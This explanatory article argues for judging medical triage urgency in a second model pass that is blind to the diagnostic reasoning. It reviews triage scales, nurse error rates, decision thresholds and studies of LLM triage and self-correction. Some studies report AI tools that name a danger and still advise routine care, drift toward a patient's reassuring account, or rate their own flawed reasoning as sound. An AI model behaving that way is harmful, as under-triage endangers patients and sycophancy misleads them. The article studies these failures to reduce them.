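# Judging medical urgency in a separate model pass, independent of the diagnostic reasoning

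## Why urgency is a different question from diagnosis

Triage is the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. Nurses do it when patients arrive at an emergency department, and chat tools now do it with large language models (programs that generate text piece by piece, each piece depending on the text before it). The model can first diagnose, listing the illnesses that could explain the complaint, and then derive the urgency from that list. Alternatively, a separate run of a model can judge urgency from the case itself, without access to the diagnostic reasoning, so that a mistake about the illness does not automatically become a mistake about how soon the patient needs help.

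The differential is the list of diagnoses that could explain a patient's complaint, usually in order of likelihood. The risk tier is the level of urgency that a nurse or a program assigns to the case, such as emergency, same day, routine or self-care. A reasoning chain is the text that a model writes step by step before its answer, and the answer depends on that text. A model pass is one run of a model from input to answer. The first pass takes the case and produces the differential, often with a risk tier of its own. The second pass is a separate run that only assigns the tier.

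Under-triage means assigning a less urgent tier than the case requires, and over-triage means assigning a more urgent one. Over-triage is also called over-escalation when the concern is the burden on services. Two rates measure how well a person or tool avoids these errors: sensitivity, the share of true emergencies that receive an urgent tier, and specificity, the share of non-emergencies that receive a less urgent one. Neither means much alone, since a tool that sends every patient to hospital has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero.

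### Sorting patients without naming a disease

The most common triage scale in United States emergency departments is the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which has five levels, from 1 for the most urgent patients to 5 for the least. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) describes the scale as a proxy for how stable a patient is and how likely to deteriorate. Only for stable patients does the nurse go on to estimate what the visit will take in tests and treatment. There are four decision points, which Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, wrote out in full as instructions for language models:

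- Point A: does the patient need an immediate life-saving intervention, for example because of shock, unresponsiveness or an active seizure? If so, the level is 1.
- Point B: is this a high-risk situation, one that could deteriorate rapidly? If so, the level is 2. The older wording that Srirag and colleagues use also puts patients here for confusion, lethargy or disorientation, and for severe pain or distress. The 2023 handbook cut two questions from this point.
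- Point C: how many different kinds of resource will the visit need? Blood and urine tests together count as one. An electrocardiogram (ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity), an X-ray and a CT scan count as one each, as do intravenous fluids or a specialist's opinion. Repeat prescriptions and simple wound care do not count. No resources means level 5, one means level 4, and two or more send the nurse on to point D.
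- Point D: are the vital signs dangerous? For an adult the limits are a heart rate above 100, a breathing rate above 20 or an oxygen saturation below 92%. Any of these moves the patient up to level 2; otherwise the level is 3.

A nurse can complete triage without writing down a disease. In the handbook's example, a triage nurse asks a colleague for a bed for "a level-1 patient," and the colleague understands that the patient is unstable without needing to be told about the condition.

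Judging urgency still requires medical knowledge. Point B draws on it heavily, because a nurse who has never learned that sweating can accompany a heart attack will not see the risk. The nurse needs to know what could be wrong and how bad it would be, but does not have to decide which explanation is most likely. With the little information available at the door, that decision would often be wrong.

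### How often nurses get the tier wrong

Nurses using this scale make many errors, which matters when judging any machine that attempts the same job. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, analysed 5.3 million adult visits to 21 emergency departments in Northern California between 2016 and 2020. They compared the level the nurse assigned with the drugs, procedures, admission and number of resources the patient turned out to need. By this measure, nurses mistriaged 32.2% of visits, over-triaging 28.9% and under-triaging 3.3%.

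The 3.3% is low mainly because most visits are not emergencies. Nurses assigned level 1 or 2 to only 65.9% of the patients who went on to receive a critical intervention. This was the scale's sensitivity in the study; the specificity was 83.4%. About a third of the critically ill therefore started in the middle or at the bottom of the queue, including stroke patients who needed clot-dissolving treatment but had received level 4. Black patients had an 18.5% higher relative risk of under-triage than White patients.

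These figures involve some hindsight, because they compare triage decisions with patients' exact needs, which were not knowable on arrival. Some patients will also have deteriorated later in ways nobody could have foreseen. Other measures give somewhat better results. Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index*, pooled 27 studies with 510,777 patients and defined a true emergency by death soon after triage or by admission to intensive care. Sensitivity was about 82% on both measures, and specificity was 70.5% for deaths and 81.7% for intensive care. Roughly one critically ill patient in five was still not assigned an urgent level.

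Triage of children appears to be worse. *Emergency Severity Index Version 4 and Triage of Pediatric Emergency Department Patients* (2024) applied the Californian group's method to them. According to the medical news outlet MDedge, nurses triaged 34.1% of more than a million visits correctly, over-triaged 58.5% and under-triaged 7.4%.

All of the Californian data predate the current version of the scale, so nurses may do better now. Still, the human baseline for a second model pass is a sensitivity between two thirds and four fifths, with many false alarms.

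### Why the likeliest diagnosis does not settle the tier

The same diagnosis can belong in different urgency tiers. One person with asthma needs a new inhaler this month and another needs an ambulance. Judging urgency from the most likely diagnosis is more dangerous when that diagnosis is harmless but a less likely one is not.

*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026), a perspective article with several authors from the company Atman Labs, illustrates this with a 41-year-old woman who tells a triage tool about a headache that began the day before. She does not mention that the pain peaked within seconds, a warning sign of bleeding around the brain, and the tool does not ask. It suggests tension headache and migraine, includes a bleed among the possibilities when prompted, and assigns her to routine follow-up. The article fairly attributes the error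 to the missing question. But the tool also kept her at routine follow-up despite listing a bleed. If the urgency tier is based only on the most likely diagnoses, the advice can be wrong even when the differential includes the emergency.

What should the tier follow instead? The standard answer comes from the physicians Pauker and Kassirer, who applied decision analysis to the choice between treating a patient and holding back. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate the basic result. Let B be the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H the net harm of treating someone who does not. Treatment is then the better choice whenever the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H). In triage, B becomes the cost of missing an emergency and H the cost of a false alarm, and the same expression reads:

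p* = C_false alarm / (C_false alarm + C_miss)

If the probability of an emergency is p, telling the patient to wait has an expected loss of p × C_miss, and sending the patient to hospital has an expected loss of (1 − p) × C_false alarm. The two are equal at the threshold p = p*, and above it sending the patient to hospital has the lower expected loss.

Suppose a patient has a 4% chance of having a heart attack, and that missing a heart attack does 100 units of harm while a needless hospital visit does 1. The expected harm is 0.04 × 100 = 4 from waiting and 0.96 × 1 = 0.96 from sending the patient to hospital. Sending the patient does less expected harm whenever the chance of a heart attack is above 1/101, or about 1%, so this patient should go, despite a 96% chance that they aren't having one. A clinician can therefore be right to judge that a heart attack is unlikely and still send the patient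 to hospital immediately.

The probabilities also add up across the differential. Suppose three dangerous conditions each have a probability of 0.5%, and missing any of them would do about the same harm. A model checking them one by one would dismiss all three, because each is below the 1% threshold. But if only one of them can be the cause, the chance that the patient has one of the three is 1.5%, which is above the threshold.

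The weak point is the estimate of how harmful each error is. If a miss is only ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold rises to about 9%, and the same patient with a 4% risk should wait. That ratio can't be determined from medicine alone, because it depends on how people value the outcomes. Djulbegovic and colleagues therefore add a term for how heavily the decision-maker weighs the harms of treatment. They also report that clinicians have not widely used the original model, because its thresholds look implausibly far from those seen in practice. False alarms also always do some harm. Sivanathan and colleagues list crowded emergency departments, cascades of investigations and alarm fatigue, and they object to any system that responds to uncertainty by referring everyone.

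The simple formula also assumes that no more information is available. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) covers the case where a test is available. Two thresholds, instead of one, then separate withholding treatment, testing and treating. In triage the test may be just one more question. A full set of tiers also needs several cut-offs, because "same day" and "emergency" are different actions with different consequences. Urgency still depends on the probability of the dangerous explanations and the harm of missing them, and the rank order of the differential contains neither.

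### An invented patient, and the two-pass layout

The running example is an invented patient, a 58-year-old with diabetes who tells a chat tool about indigestion after a meal. The tool asks what the meal was, whether this has happened before and which medicines the patient takes. The patient mentions sweating only late in the conversation, and in passing.

A single reasoning chain might start with the patient's own word, indigestion, and connect it with the meal. It might then rank reflux first, followed by an inflamed stomach lining and gallstones, with a heart attack near the bottom, and attribute the sweating to discomfort. The resulting advice would be to try an antacid and book a routine appointment. The ranking may well be right, but if the chance of a heart attack is 4%, as in the example above, the advice is wrong by a wide margin.

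This patient's ESI level depends on what the nurse has heard and expects to order, even though the illness is the same in each case. If the nurse has heard only about indigestion and expects to give only an antacid tablet, the patient needs no resources and is assigned level 5. A nurse who wants an ECG and blood tests counts two resources and uses the vital signs to choose between levels 3 and 2. A nurse who considers the age, the diabetes and the sweating together has good reason to stop at point B and assign level 2.

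Real patients do present this way. *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2025) studied 5,929 patients with one of three diagnoses: a tear in the wall of the aorta, a bleed around the brain, or the type of heart attack most visible on an ECG. Of the 4,534 heart attack patients, about one in five did not have chest pain listed among their first two complaints, and nurses assigned 16.1% to level 3. Nurses under-triaged 36.7% of the whole group, although that figure includes patients at level 2 who needed level 1.

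Diabetes is a less direct warning. In the 2023 study, patients on insulin or a sulfonylurea (a tablet that lowers blood sugar) had a 30% higher relative risk of under-triage. But many of those cases involved concentrated glucose, which suggests low blood sugar more than hidden heart attacks.

In the 2025 study, under-triaged patients with a bleed around the brain waited about 33 minutes longer for an order for blood pressure medicine. For the heart attack patients, the difference in time to an ECG order was under a minute. The hospitals had a protocol for triage nurses to obtain a rapid ECG, which probably made up for the wrong triage level. Someone using a chat tool at home has no such protocol, so a wrong urgency tier is harder to recover from.

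In the two-pass layout, both passes receive the same transcript. The first pass writes its reasoning, its differential and, if the designers want one, an urgency tier. The second pass only assigns a tier. Blinding means withholding the first pass's output from the second pass until the second has assigned its tier. Once both passes have assigned a tier, a rule combines them. One option, the higher-of-two rule, gives the case the more urgent tier. Designers can also add a fixed safety rule, a coded condition such as a dangerous vital sign that sets a minimum tier regardless of the model output.

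For the invented patient, the first pass would still rank reflux as the most likely diagnosis and advise a routine appointment. The second pass, working without the differential, might assign "emergency" because of the patient's age, diabetes and sweating. The higher-of-two rule would then send the patient to hospital, even though reflux could remain the leading diagnosis.

A separate urgency pass might reduce errors, but the benefit is uncertain. Systems with several model runs are common. In *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine*, Vatsal, Dubey and Singh (2026) found a multi-agent design in about 82% of the 49 medical studies they reviewed, but that count does not show how many of those systems kept one run blind to another. Blinding also removes only one source of error. Both passes still receive the word "indigestion" in the opening lines, and both may be prone to anchoring, which means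 giving too much weight to early information or an early opinion. Srirag and colleagues found this tendency in every model they tested. How much a second pass adds therefore depends on error correlation, the degree to which the two passes are wrong on the same cases beyond what chance would produce.

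## How a diagnostic error reaches the urgency decision

A second pass only helps with mistakes it does not also make, so it matters where a mistake comes from. A tool could send the 58-year-old with indigestion to a routine appointment for several reasons. It may give the opening complaint more weight than everything the patient adds later. It may leave a heart attack off the differential, or take the tier from whichever diagnosis comes first. One mistaken sentence in the reasoning chain can distort everything after it, and sometimes a model lists the danger but still assigns a low tier. Several of these errors can happen in one case, and the advice the patient reads looks much the same whichever was responsible.

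### When the opening complaint outweighs the rest

The patient opens with "indigestion", the tool's questions follow from that word, and the sweating only comes up late. Srirag and colleagues tested a similar situation. They cut off a conversation between a nurse and a patient at five checkpoints and had models assign an ESI level at each one. The first checkpoint came after the first four turns, which contain the main complaint, and the others came after a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the remaining turns.

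They tested six models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5, and a smaller and a larger version of each of the open models Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. Language models wrote 425 of the conversations from real emergency department records, and two experienced emergency clinicians wrote another 50. They scored the models by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the correct level and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It counts an error of two levels four times as heavily as an error of one.

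The models scored 0.59 to 0.70 when given the complete written record. On the simulated conversations, they scored 0.32 to 0.47 after the opening turns and 0.33 to 0.46 at the end. The rest of the conversation, including the vital signs and medical history, produced no measurable improvement, and both Qwen models became significantly worse. Scores on the clinician-written conversations were higher (0.42 to 0.64 after the opening turns) but didn't clearly improve either, although the margin of error is wide with 50 conversations.

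To find out what the models relied on, Srirag and colleagues altered the conversations in six ways. They shuffled the turns, deleted the opening four, moved those four to the end, or deleted one or both of two later stretches. Deleting later stretches hardly changed the scores. Deleting the opening turns lowered them by between 0.02 and 0.21 at the first checkpoint. By the end of the conversation, the drop was between 0.01 and 0.09, probably because later turns often reveal the complaint anyway.

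Moving the complaint to the end brought the final scores roughly back to normal. The complaint counted about as much when it came last, so its content seems to matter more than its position. This makes "anchoring" an imperfect term, since it usually implies that information counts for more because it came early. For the invented patient, moving the sweating to the top of the transcript might therefore not help much. Some reliance on the complaint is correct, since ESI's first two decision points depend heavily on it.

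The models could find the later evidence when asked to. Srirag and colleagues had Claude and GPT pick out warning signs from the later turns of the simulated conversations. The two models agreed on an average of 3.8 signs in the most urgent cases and 1.8 in the least urgent. What failed was the step from those signs to a level. The researchers measured this with surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct level:

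S = −ln P(correct level | conversation so far)

A model that spread its probability evenly over the five levels would have a surprisal of ln 5, or about 1.6. On the simulated conversations, all four open models started above that, and their average surprisal rose by 0.74 to 1.82 by the end. This corresponds to the correct level becoming roughly two to six times less probable to the models as evidence came in. On the clinician-written conversations, surprisal rose for three of the models and fell for the smaller Gemma.

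In a further test, the models could commit to an urgency level at a checkpoint or wait for more of the conversation. Most committed after a quarter or half of the remaining turns. Three clinicians who worked through the same 50 simulated conversations tended to wait longer. Their agreement with the correct level was between 0.887 and 0.943. The best model, the larger Gemma, reached 0.295, followed by GPT-5.5 at 0.280 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.215.

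The clinicians' scores look almost too good, given how often nurses mistriage real patients. The three clinicians had between three months and two years of emergency department experience, and they co-authored the paper. Each conversation also came from a record whose level was already known, so the text may contain clearer clues than real patients give. But the models read the same text, and it is hard to explain such a wide gap by the test material alone.

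None of these triage prompts included a request for a diagnosis. The standard prompt contained the ESI rules, the conversation, and an instruction to give only a level, and it ran with extended reasoning switched off. This is very nearly a blinded second pass, yet the answers still depended too heavily on the complaint, so removing the differential can't prevent every error of this kind. Switching reasoning on, requesting a step-by-step plan, or taking a majority vote over five answers mostly lowered the scores.

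### A danger that never reaches the list

Suppose the model does take the sweating into account and gives a heart attack a small probability. Whether that affects the tier can depend on the output format. For example, Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026), a benchmark from a company that makes clinical software, ties urgency to the differential. The model reads a summary of a synthetic patient's age, sex, symptoms and history, then lists up to five diagnoses, each with a probability of at least 2%. It may then flag one condition as concerning, but only from that list. The scoring program treats a flag for a dangerous condition as a decision to escalate, meaning that the clinician should do more than routine care at this visit.

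Under these rules, a model that has left heart attack off the list cannot use a possible heart attack as a reason to escalate. The 2% floor makes this worse because it is higher than the threshold of about 1% in the earlier heart attack example. A heart attack with a probability of 1.5% would warrant a hospital visit but never make the list. The same is true of several smaller dangers that pass the threshold only when their probabilities are combined. The format can therefore prevent the correct decision even when the model's medical knowledge and probabilities are right.

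The benchmark can't measure how often this happens, because it has no version in which the model may flag a condition outside its list. The best models do well despite the restriction. On 900 cases, Claude Opus 5.5 missed 1.9% of the serious ones and GPT-6 Astra 2.2%, while the much older and smaller Llama 3.1 8B missed 49.4%. However, in the serious cases the summary makes a dangerous condition plausible. The developers excluded ambiguous cases, and in their audit reviewers judged 27.0% of model answers on the excluded cases unsafe, compared with 14.8% on the included ones. A patient with a 1.5% chance of a heart attack resembles the excluded cases more than the included ones.

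AI models also wrote the reference answers used to validate the benchmark. The two reviewers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, rank second and fourth on it, and the top-ranked Claude Opus 5.5 helped draft the scoring rules. Clinicians have not finished their check. These are good reasons to be cautious about the ranking, but the problem with the list comes from its format.

### Taking the tier from the diagnosis

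A correct diagnosis can lead to the wrong urgency tier if the tool treats everyone with that diagnosis alike. For example, the original scoring rule of MedSafe-Dx gave each condition one fixed severity and required escalation whenever one of the three leading diagnoses was severe enough. Cortico Health Technologies later compared the rule's labels with the AI-written reference on 142 cases, found 37 disagreements, and traced 25 of them to the fixed severities. One patient had anaemia, black stools and a prescription for a blood thinner, a combination that suggests bleeding in the gut. The old rule labelled this patient "benign", as it would a patient with uncomplicated anaemia.

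That error arose because a table, not a language model, converted diagnoses into urgency and could not take the black stools into account. A language model can make a similar error without a table. After writing "most likely reflux", it may continue with "book a routine appointment" because that is the usual advice for reflux. The invented patient's age, diabetes and sweating then affect the urgency tier only through their effect on the diagnosis, which in this case was too small.

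It is hard to tell from models' answers how often they take this shortcut, because a model can rate reflux as "routine" with or without considering a heart problem. A blinded second pass isn't given a diagnosis to convert into an urgency rating, but it could still form its own, particularly if it is prompted to explain what is wrong with the patient.

### Building on an earlier mistake

In a single reasoning chain the tier usually comes last, so it depends on everything the model has already written. Let x be the case, r the reasoning, d the differential and t the tier. The probability of a complete answer is then

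P(r, d, t | x) = P(r | x) × P(d | x, r) × P(t | x, r, d)

The last factor, the tier decision, depends on the model's own reasoning and differential as well as on the case. Suppose the model writes that the sweating is probably due to discomfort. When it then chooses the tier, its context contains both the patient's report of sweating and a harmless explanation for it. In principle the model can overrule the explanation, but models often fail to correct their own reasoning. A blinded second pass draws its tier from P(t | x), perhaps after some reasoning of its own, without the harmless explanation in its context.

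This follows from how the models generate text, but there is little evidence on how much harm it does in triage. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) simulated patients who reported their symptoms accurately, exaggerated them or played them down. Seven open models judged the urgency as the conversation went on. Their judgement was worse when they took an active part in the conversation and their own replies stayed in the context.

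That result could mean that models follow what they have already written. It would also fit a simpler explanation, that talking to a patient makes a model more inclined to go along with the patient's account. In a related task about social conflicts, the same models sided with the user more when they took part in the conversation than when they only read the same evidence. All seven models belonged to the older Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, so the result may not carry over to current systems.

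However, one experiment did not find that a benign diagnosis in the context makes models less likely to escalate. Cortico Health Technologies reran its 900 cases on seven models, adding one line that gave the clinician's working diagnosis, which was always a benign condition. After correction for multiple comparisons, no model's results changed significantly. The open model gpt-oss-120b came closest to the expected worsening, with more missed emergencies and more false alarms. Llama 3.1 8B escalated more often, in 45.8% of cases instead of 38.0%.

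This result is evidence against the idea that any mention of a benign diagnosis lowers the urgency tier. However, the test could have missed a moderate effect on some of the models. The added line was also a bare statement from someone else, and a chain of reasoning that explains away each symptom might be more persuasive. In both versions of the test, the model wrote its own differential before deciding on the flag, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen without a differential.

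### The danger is named and the tier stays low

For the invented patient, an answer with this error would mention the heart, note that sweating can be a warning sign, and then recommend an appointment this week. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, reported answers of this kind from OpenAI's consumer health tool, which they tested within days of its launch. They wrote 60 case descriptions across 21 clinical fields and ran each in 16 versions, for 960 responses. The versions varied the patient's race, gender and difficulty getting care, and whether other people had played down the symptoms. The tool had to write a short explanation and then choose one of four lettered options, ranging from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now.

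The tool under-triaged clear emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (52%). The 64 responses covered only two conditions, and 28 of the 33 errors came from one of them, an asthma attack in a 36-year-old who had wheezed for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. The patient's oxygen was slightly low and carbon dioxide slightly high, which together can mean the lungs are about to fail. According to Ramaswamy and colleagues, the tool identified the carbon dioxide as an early warning sign but then explained it away, partly because the patient was "still speaking in full sentences". It recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

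The other five involved a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes who had diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. At least one answer correctly named early or mild ketoacidosis but still recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, although even mild ketoacidosis needs emergency care. All five errors occurred in versions that included test results, and none in the 16 versions that described only symptoms and history. Several explanations cited the normal potassium and kidney results as reassuring. The numbers are small, but extra data may give a model more reasons to underestimate the urgency. The diagnosis was correct in these cases, so a better differential would not have corrected the urgency tier.

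During peer review, one reviewer objected that the 52% was based on a small number of emergencies. Ramaswamy and colleagues conceded this but replied that the failures were unambiguous and could harm patients. They also tested four textbook emergencies (stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), and the tool chose the emergency department in all 128 responses. The reviewer then noted that most of the 16 variations had barely affected the answers, so the 960 responses amounted to far fewer than 960 separate tests. These results suggest that the tool recognised emergencies with a classic presentation but failed badly on one condition where the danger lay in how it was developing.

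In borderline cases, where the doctors who set the correct answers had accepted two neighbouring tiers, the remarks playing down the symptoms raised the share of changed answers from 3.3% to 13.3%. The odds ratio for these cases was 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). It is higher than the 4.5 or so that the percentages alone would give because it comes from a statistical model that accounts for differences between cases. Only 21 of the 40 changes were towards less urgent care, and by the study's own counts about three of the 480 borderline responses fell below the acceptable range. In clear cases that needed care within two days or sooner, the remarks had no significant effect on under-triage. The odds ratio is therefore stronger evidence of unstable answers than of missed emergencies.

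Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, blamed much of the under-triage on the test itself. The original prompt resembled an exam: it demanded a single letter, told the tool to use only the information in the message, and ruled out clarifying questions. They gave five models the same asthma case 25 times with a forced letter and 25 times with a free-text answer, and counted how often each model recommended emergency care:

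| Model | Forced letter | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

For three of the models, the answer format determined the outcome. The effect was much smaller across a wider set of 17 scenarios, where accuracy rose from 63.6% with exam-style prompts to 70.1% with messages like ones a patient might type. When the researchers used the exact prompts from the original study, the pattern reversed. GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in all 16 versions of each case, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 7 of 16 for asthma and 9 of 16 for ketoacidosis. These results suggest that a model's success with one wording doesn't reliably predict its success with another.

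The reply has weaknesses too. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not access ChatGPT Health in their region, so they tested general models instead. Language models wrote the scenarios for the main experiments, and two of the tested models judged the free-text answers. OpenAI made a similar objection to the original study, telling Pulse Today that it did not reflect how people typically use the tool. Given both papers, 52% is not a defensible estimate of how often the tool under-triages real emergencies. The papers also make it hard to trust a tier just because the explanation above it is sensible.

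The reply's title goes too far in one respect, because a triage system has to sort patients into a small number of categories, which makes forced choice part of the job as well as a feature of the test. The second pass exists to make this choice. If it returns only a letter, it may under-triage the asthma patient for the same reason GPT-5.2 did, and hiding the first pass from it would make no difference.

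A demanding main task might also cause a model to overlook an emergency. In *MortalMATH*, Lanzeray, Meilliez and colleagues (2026) combined ten algebra problems with 15 personal situations, ranging from a noisy airport to a snake bite. In one, the user's face is going numb, but they still ask for help with the assignment. At the most urgent levels, Llama 3.1 8B refused to do the algebra in up to about 80% of cases. Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1 nano almost never refused, and more than 90% of their solutions were correct. Telling the strongest reasoning models to put the user's safety above everything else made little difference.

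Lanzeray and colleagues counted any answer with a boxed solution as a failure to refuse, even if the model first told the user to call an ambulance. Some of the situations were medically unsound, such as the smell of burnt toast as a sign of stroke, and most of the models were small. Diagnosis is also much more closely related to urgency than algebra is. Still, a model can rank the causes of indigestion well without considering how soon the patient needs help. Giving urgency its own pass stops it from competing with diagnosis, whether or not that pass is blinded to the diagnostic reasoning.

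### Which errors a fresh pass can catch

A separate urgency pass is most likely to avoid errors that the first pass made in its reasoning. If the first pass explained away the sweating, ran out of room on its list of diagnoses, or recommended a routine appointment because it had diagnosed reflux, the second pass starts without any of that text. But the same model reading the same case may produce the same bad argument again.

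Blinding the second pass to the differential doesn't remove errors in the input, because both passes read the same transcript. If the tool never asks about sweating and the patient never mentions it, neither pass can use it. The same applies to the woman whose headache peaked within seconds but who was never asked how it began. Both passes also read a relative's remark that it's probably nothing, and the word "indigestion".

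Gaps in knowledge and shared habits may also remain when the passes are separated. A model that has learned to treat mild ketoacidosis as something that can wait until tomorrow will probably do so in either pass. Srirag and colleagues found that every model they tested under-triaged patients at level 1 and that predictions clustered at levels 2 and 3. A second pass with the same tendency would also rate emergencies too close to the middle of the scale, which would raise the error correlation.

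How much a blinded pass helps depends on how often it errs when the first pass's reasoning is misleading. In an invented example, that reasoning is misleading in 20% of emergencies. The first pass under-triages half of those and 5% of the rest, or 14% overall (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.05). If a blinded pass under-triaged only 5% of both groups, its overall rate would be 5%. But the cases with misleading reasoning are probably harder for any model. If the blinded pass under-triaged 25% of them and still 5% of the rest, its overall rate would be 9%, and at 50% it would be no better than the first pass. This example compares the two passes before any rule combines their urgency tiers.

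None of the experiments above compared the tier a model wrote after its own differential with the tier it wrote without one, so none measured this difference directly. A developer could measure it by collecting emergencies that the first pass under-triaged and running the blinded pass on them. The developer would also have to rerun the first pass several times on the same cases, because a model's answers vary between runs and some errors would disappear by chance. Only errors that persist in the reruns and disappear in the blinded pass are good evidence that the diagnostic reasoning caused the under-triage.

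## What the second pass is allowed to see

A new model run can access earlier runs only through its context, the text it reads before it answers. A program assembles that text, so the independence of the second pass depends on what the program includes. Two triage tools could both be advertised as having a separate urgency check, even if one gives the second pass the whole diagnostic argument and the other gives it only the patient's words.

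### Four degrees of separation

With x again standing for the case, r and d for the first pass's reasoning and differential, and t for the tier, designers have four main options, starting with the least separation:

- Same conversation: the program asks the model to re-check the urgency right after its answer. All of the reasoning is still in the context, so the tier comes from P(t | x, r, d).
- Fresh context with the differential: a new run reads the case and the list of diagnoses, but not the argument behind the list. The tier comes from P(t | x, d).
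- Fresh context with a summary: a new run reads only a summary, s, that the first pass wrote. The tier comes from P(t | s).
- Fresh context with the raw case: a new run reads the patient's messages and the measurements, and nothing that the first pass concluded. The tier comes from P(t | x).

The second pass is blinded only if it sees the raw case alone. Giving it a summary can be worse than showing it the differential, even with the diagnoses removed, because the summary may omit a finding that matters. If a summary of the 58-year-old with indigestion leaves out the sweating, a run that sees only that summary can't take it into account, while a run that reads the transcript alongside the differential can still find the sweating and disagree.

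### Asking the same conversation to check itself

The simplest option is to ask the model, in the same conversation, whether its advice was right. Huang, Chen and colleagues tested this on school mathematics and common-sense questions in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). The model answered, reviewed its answer and answered again, with no outside feedback on whether it was right. GPT-4's accuracy in mathematics fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. On the common-sense questions, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1%, often because it replaced a correct answer with a wrong one that looked relevant. Earlier papers reported gains from similar procedures, but they used the answer key to stop the model from revising answers that were already correct.

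Those models are long out of date, so the percentages don't apply to current models, but the reason for the failure may. A re-check adds no information about the patient, and the request itself can push the model towards a different answer. In triage, this could turn a correct "emergency" into "routine", or the reverse.

Do models fail to correct themselves because they don't know better, or because they don't use what they know? Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated the two explanations by placing an identical error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, and counting how often the model still reached the correct answer. Tsui's "blind spot" is the share of corrections that disappear when the error is in the model's own reply:

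blind spot = 1 − P(correct | error in the model's reply) / P(correct | error in the user's message)

A model that recovers from 80% of the errors in a user's message, but only 28% of the same errors in its own reply, has a blind spot of 65%. The average blind spot across 14 open models without extended reasoning was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so a small change to the prompt may provide much of the benefit of a fresh context.

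However, these were planted errors. Tsui also took mistakes that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and moved them into the user's message. The models then caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. If triage mistakes behave the same way, a fresh context that still includes the differential would correct about one in ten at best. Tsui did not test blinding, where the model never reads the mistake.

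Other experiments also favour a fresh context, with similar limits. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models' ratings separated working code from broken code almost perfectly in a fresh context (0.99, where 0.5 is chance) and less well in the conversation that had produced the code (0.89 to 0.92). In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) compared four ways of reviewing the same work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each received five planted errors, and the same model then looked for the errors. Reviews were scored by F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported errors that were right.

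| What the reviewer had in its context | F1 |
|---|---|
| Fresh session, the work only | 28.6% |
| Same session, first review | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, the work and the original request | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.7% |

Of the three alternatives, the fresh session clearly beat only a second review in the same session (p = 0.004). Song's first version of the paper claimed that it beat all three. Song withdrew that claim after an audit found that the fresh session had come first in just one of three runs and that the records of one same-session run were unreliable. The same-session reviews were also in Korean, while the others were in English. A fresh session seems to be the better place for a second review, but these data don't show that it beats a single self-review.

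Removing more context doesn't always help. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) gave the same 30 pieces to reviewers from other developers, with and without the original request. Withholding the request raised F1 by 2.2 and 3.0 points for the two weaker reviewers and lowered it by 0.2 for the strongest, but Song did not test whether any of these differences exceeded chance. A triage designer therefore has a reason to withhold the first pass's conclusions, but not to withhold facts as well.

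A model's agreement with its own earlier output can be a poor sign of reliability. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models produce something meant to meet a criterion, such as a valid example of a medical concept, and then judge whether it did. Models that agreed with themselves more also repeated more medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed, even after the researchers adjusted for scores on medical exam questions.

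That pattern held between models, but within a single model, self-agreement on a topic did not predict where it would go wrong. The comparison covered only ten models and had no experimental control, so it is also weak grounds for picking one model over another. Mancoridis and Hitzig's triage example is still relevant, because models often pointed in the right general direction but left out the warning signs that should send the patient to hospital sooner. A model that rates its own incomplete reasoning as complete won't catch the omission when asked to check.

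### Answering without the draft in view

In the fresh-context experiments by Tsui, Khullar and Song, the reviewer still read the work it was judging. An older experiment tested hiding that work. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) had a model draft an answer, write questions to check the draft's facts, answer those questions and then revise. In the joint version, the model answered the questions with the draft in its context. In an intermediate version, it answered them all together without the draft. In the factored version, it answered each question in a separate run, also without the draft.

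The task was to list people of a given profession born in a given city. Llama 65B got 17% of the names right without checking, 29% with the joint version, 36% with the intermediate one and 32% with the factored one. On a harder set of lists, the figures were 12%, 15%, 21% and 22%. Most of the gain over the joint version came from hiding the draft, since splitting the questions into separate runs made no consistent difference. Each set had only about 55 questions, and the model is very old, but the comparison isolates the effect of hiding the draft.

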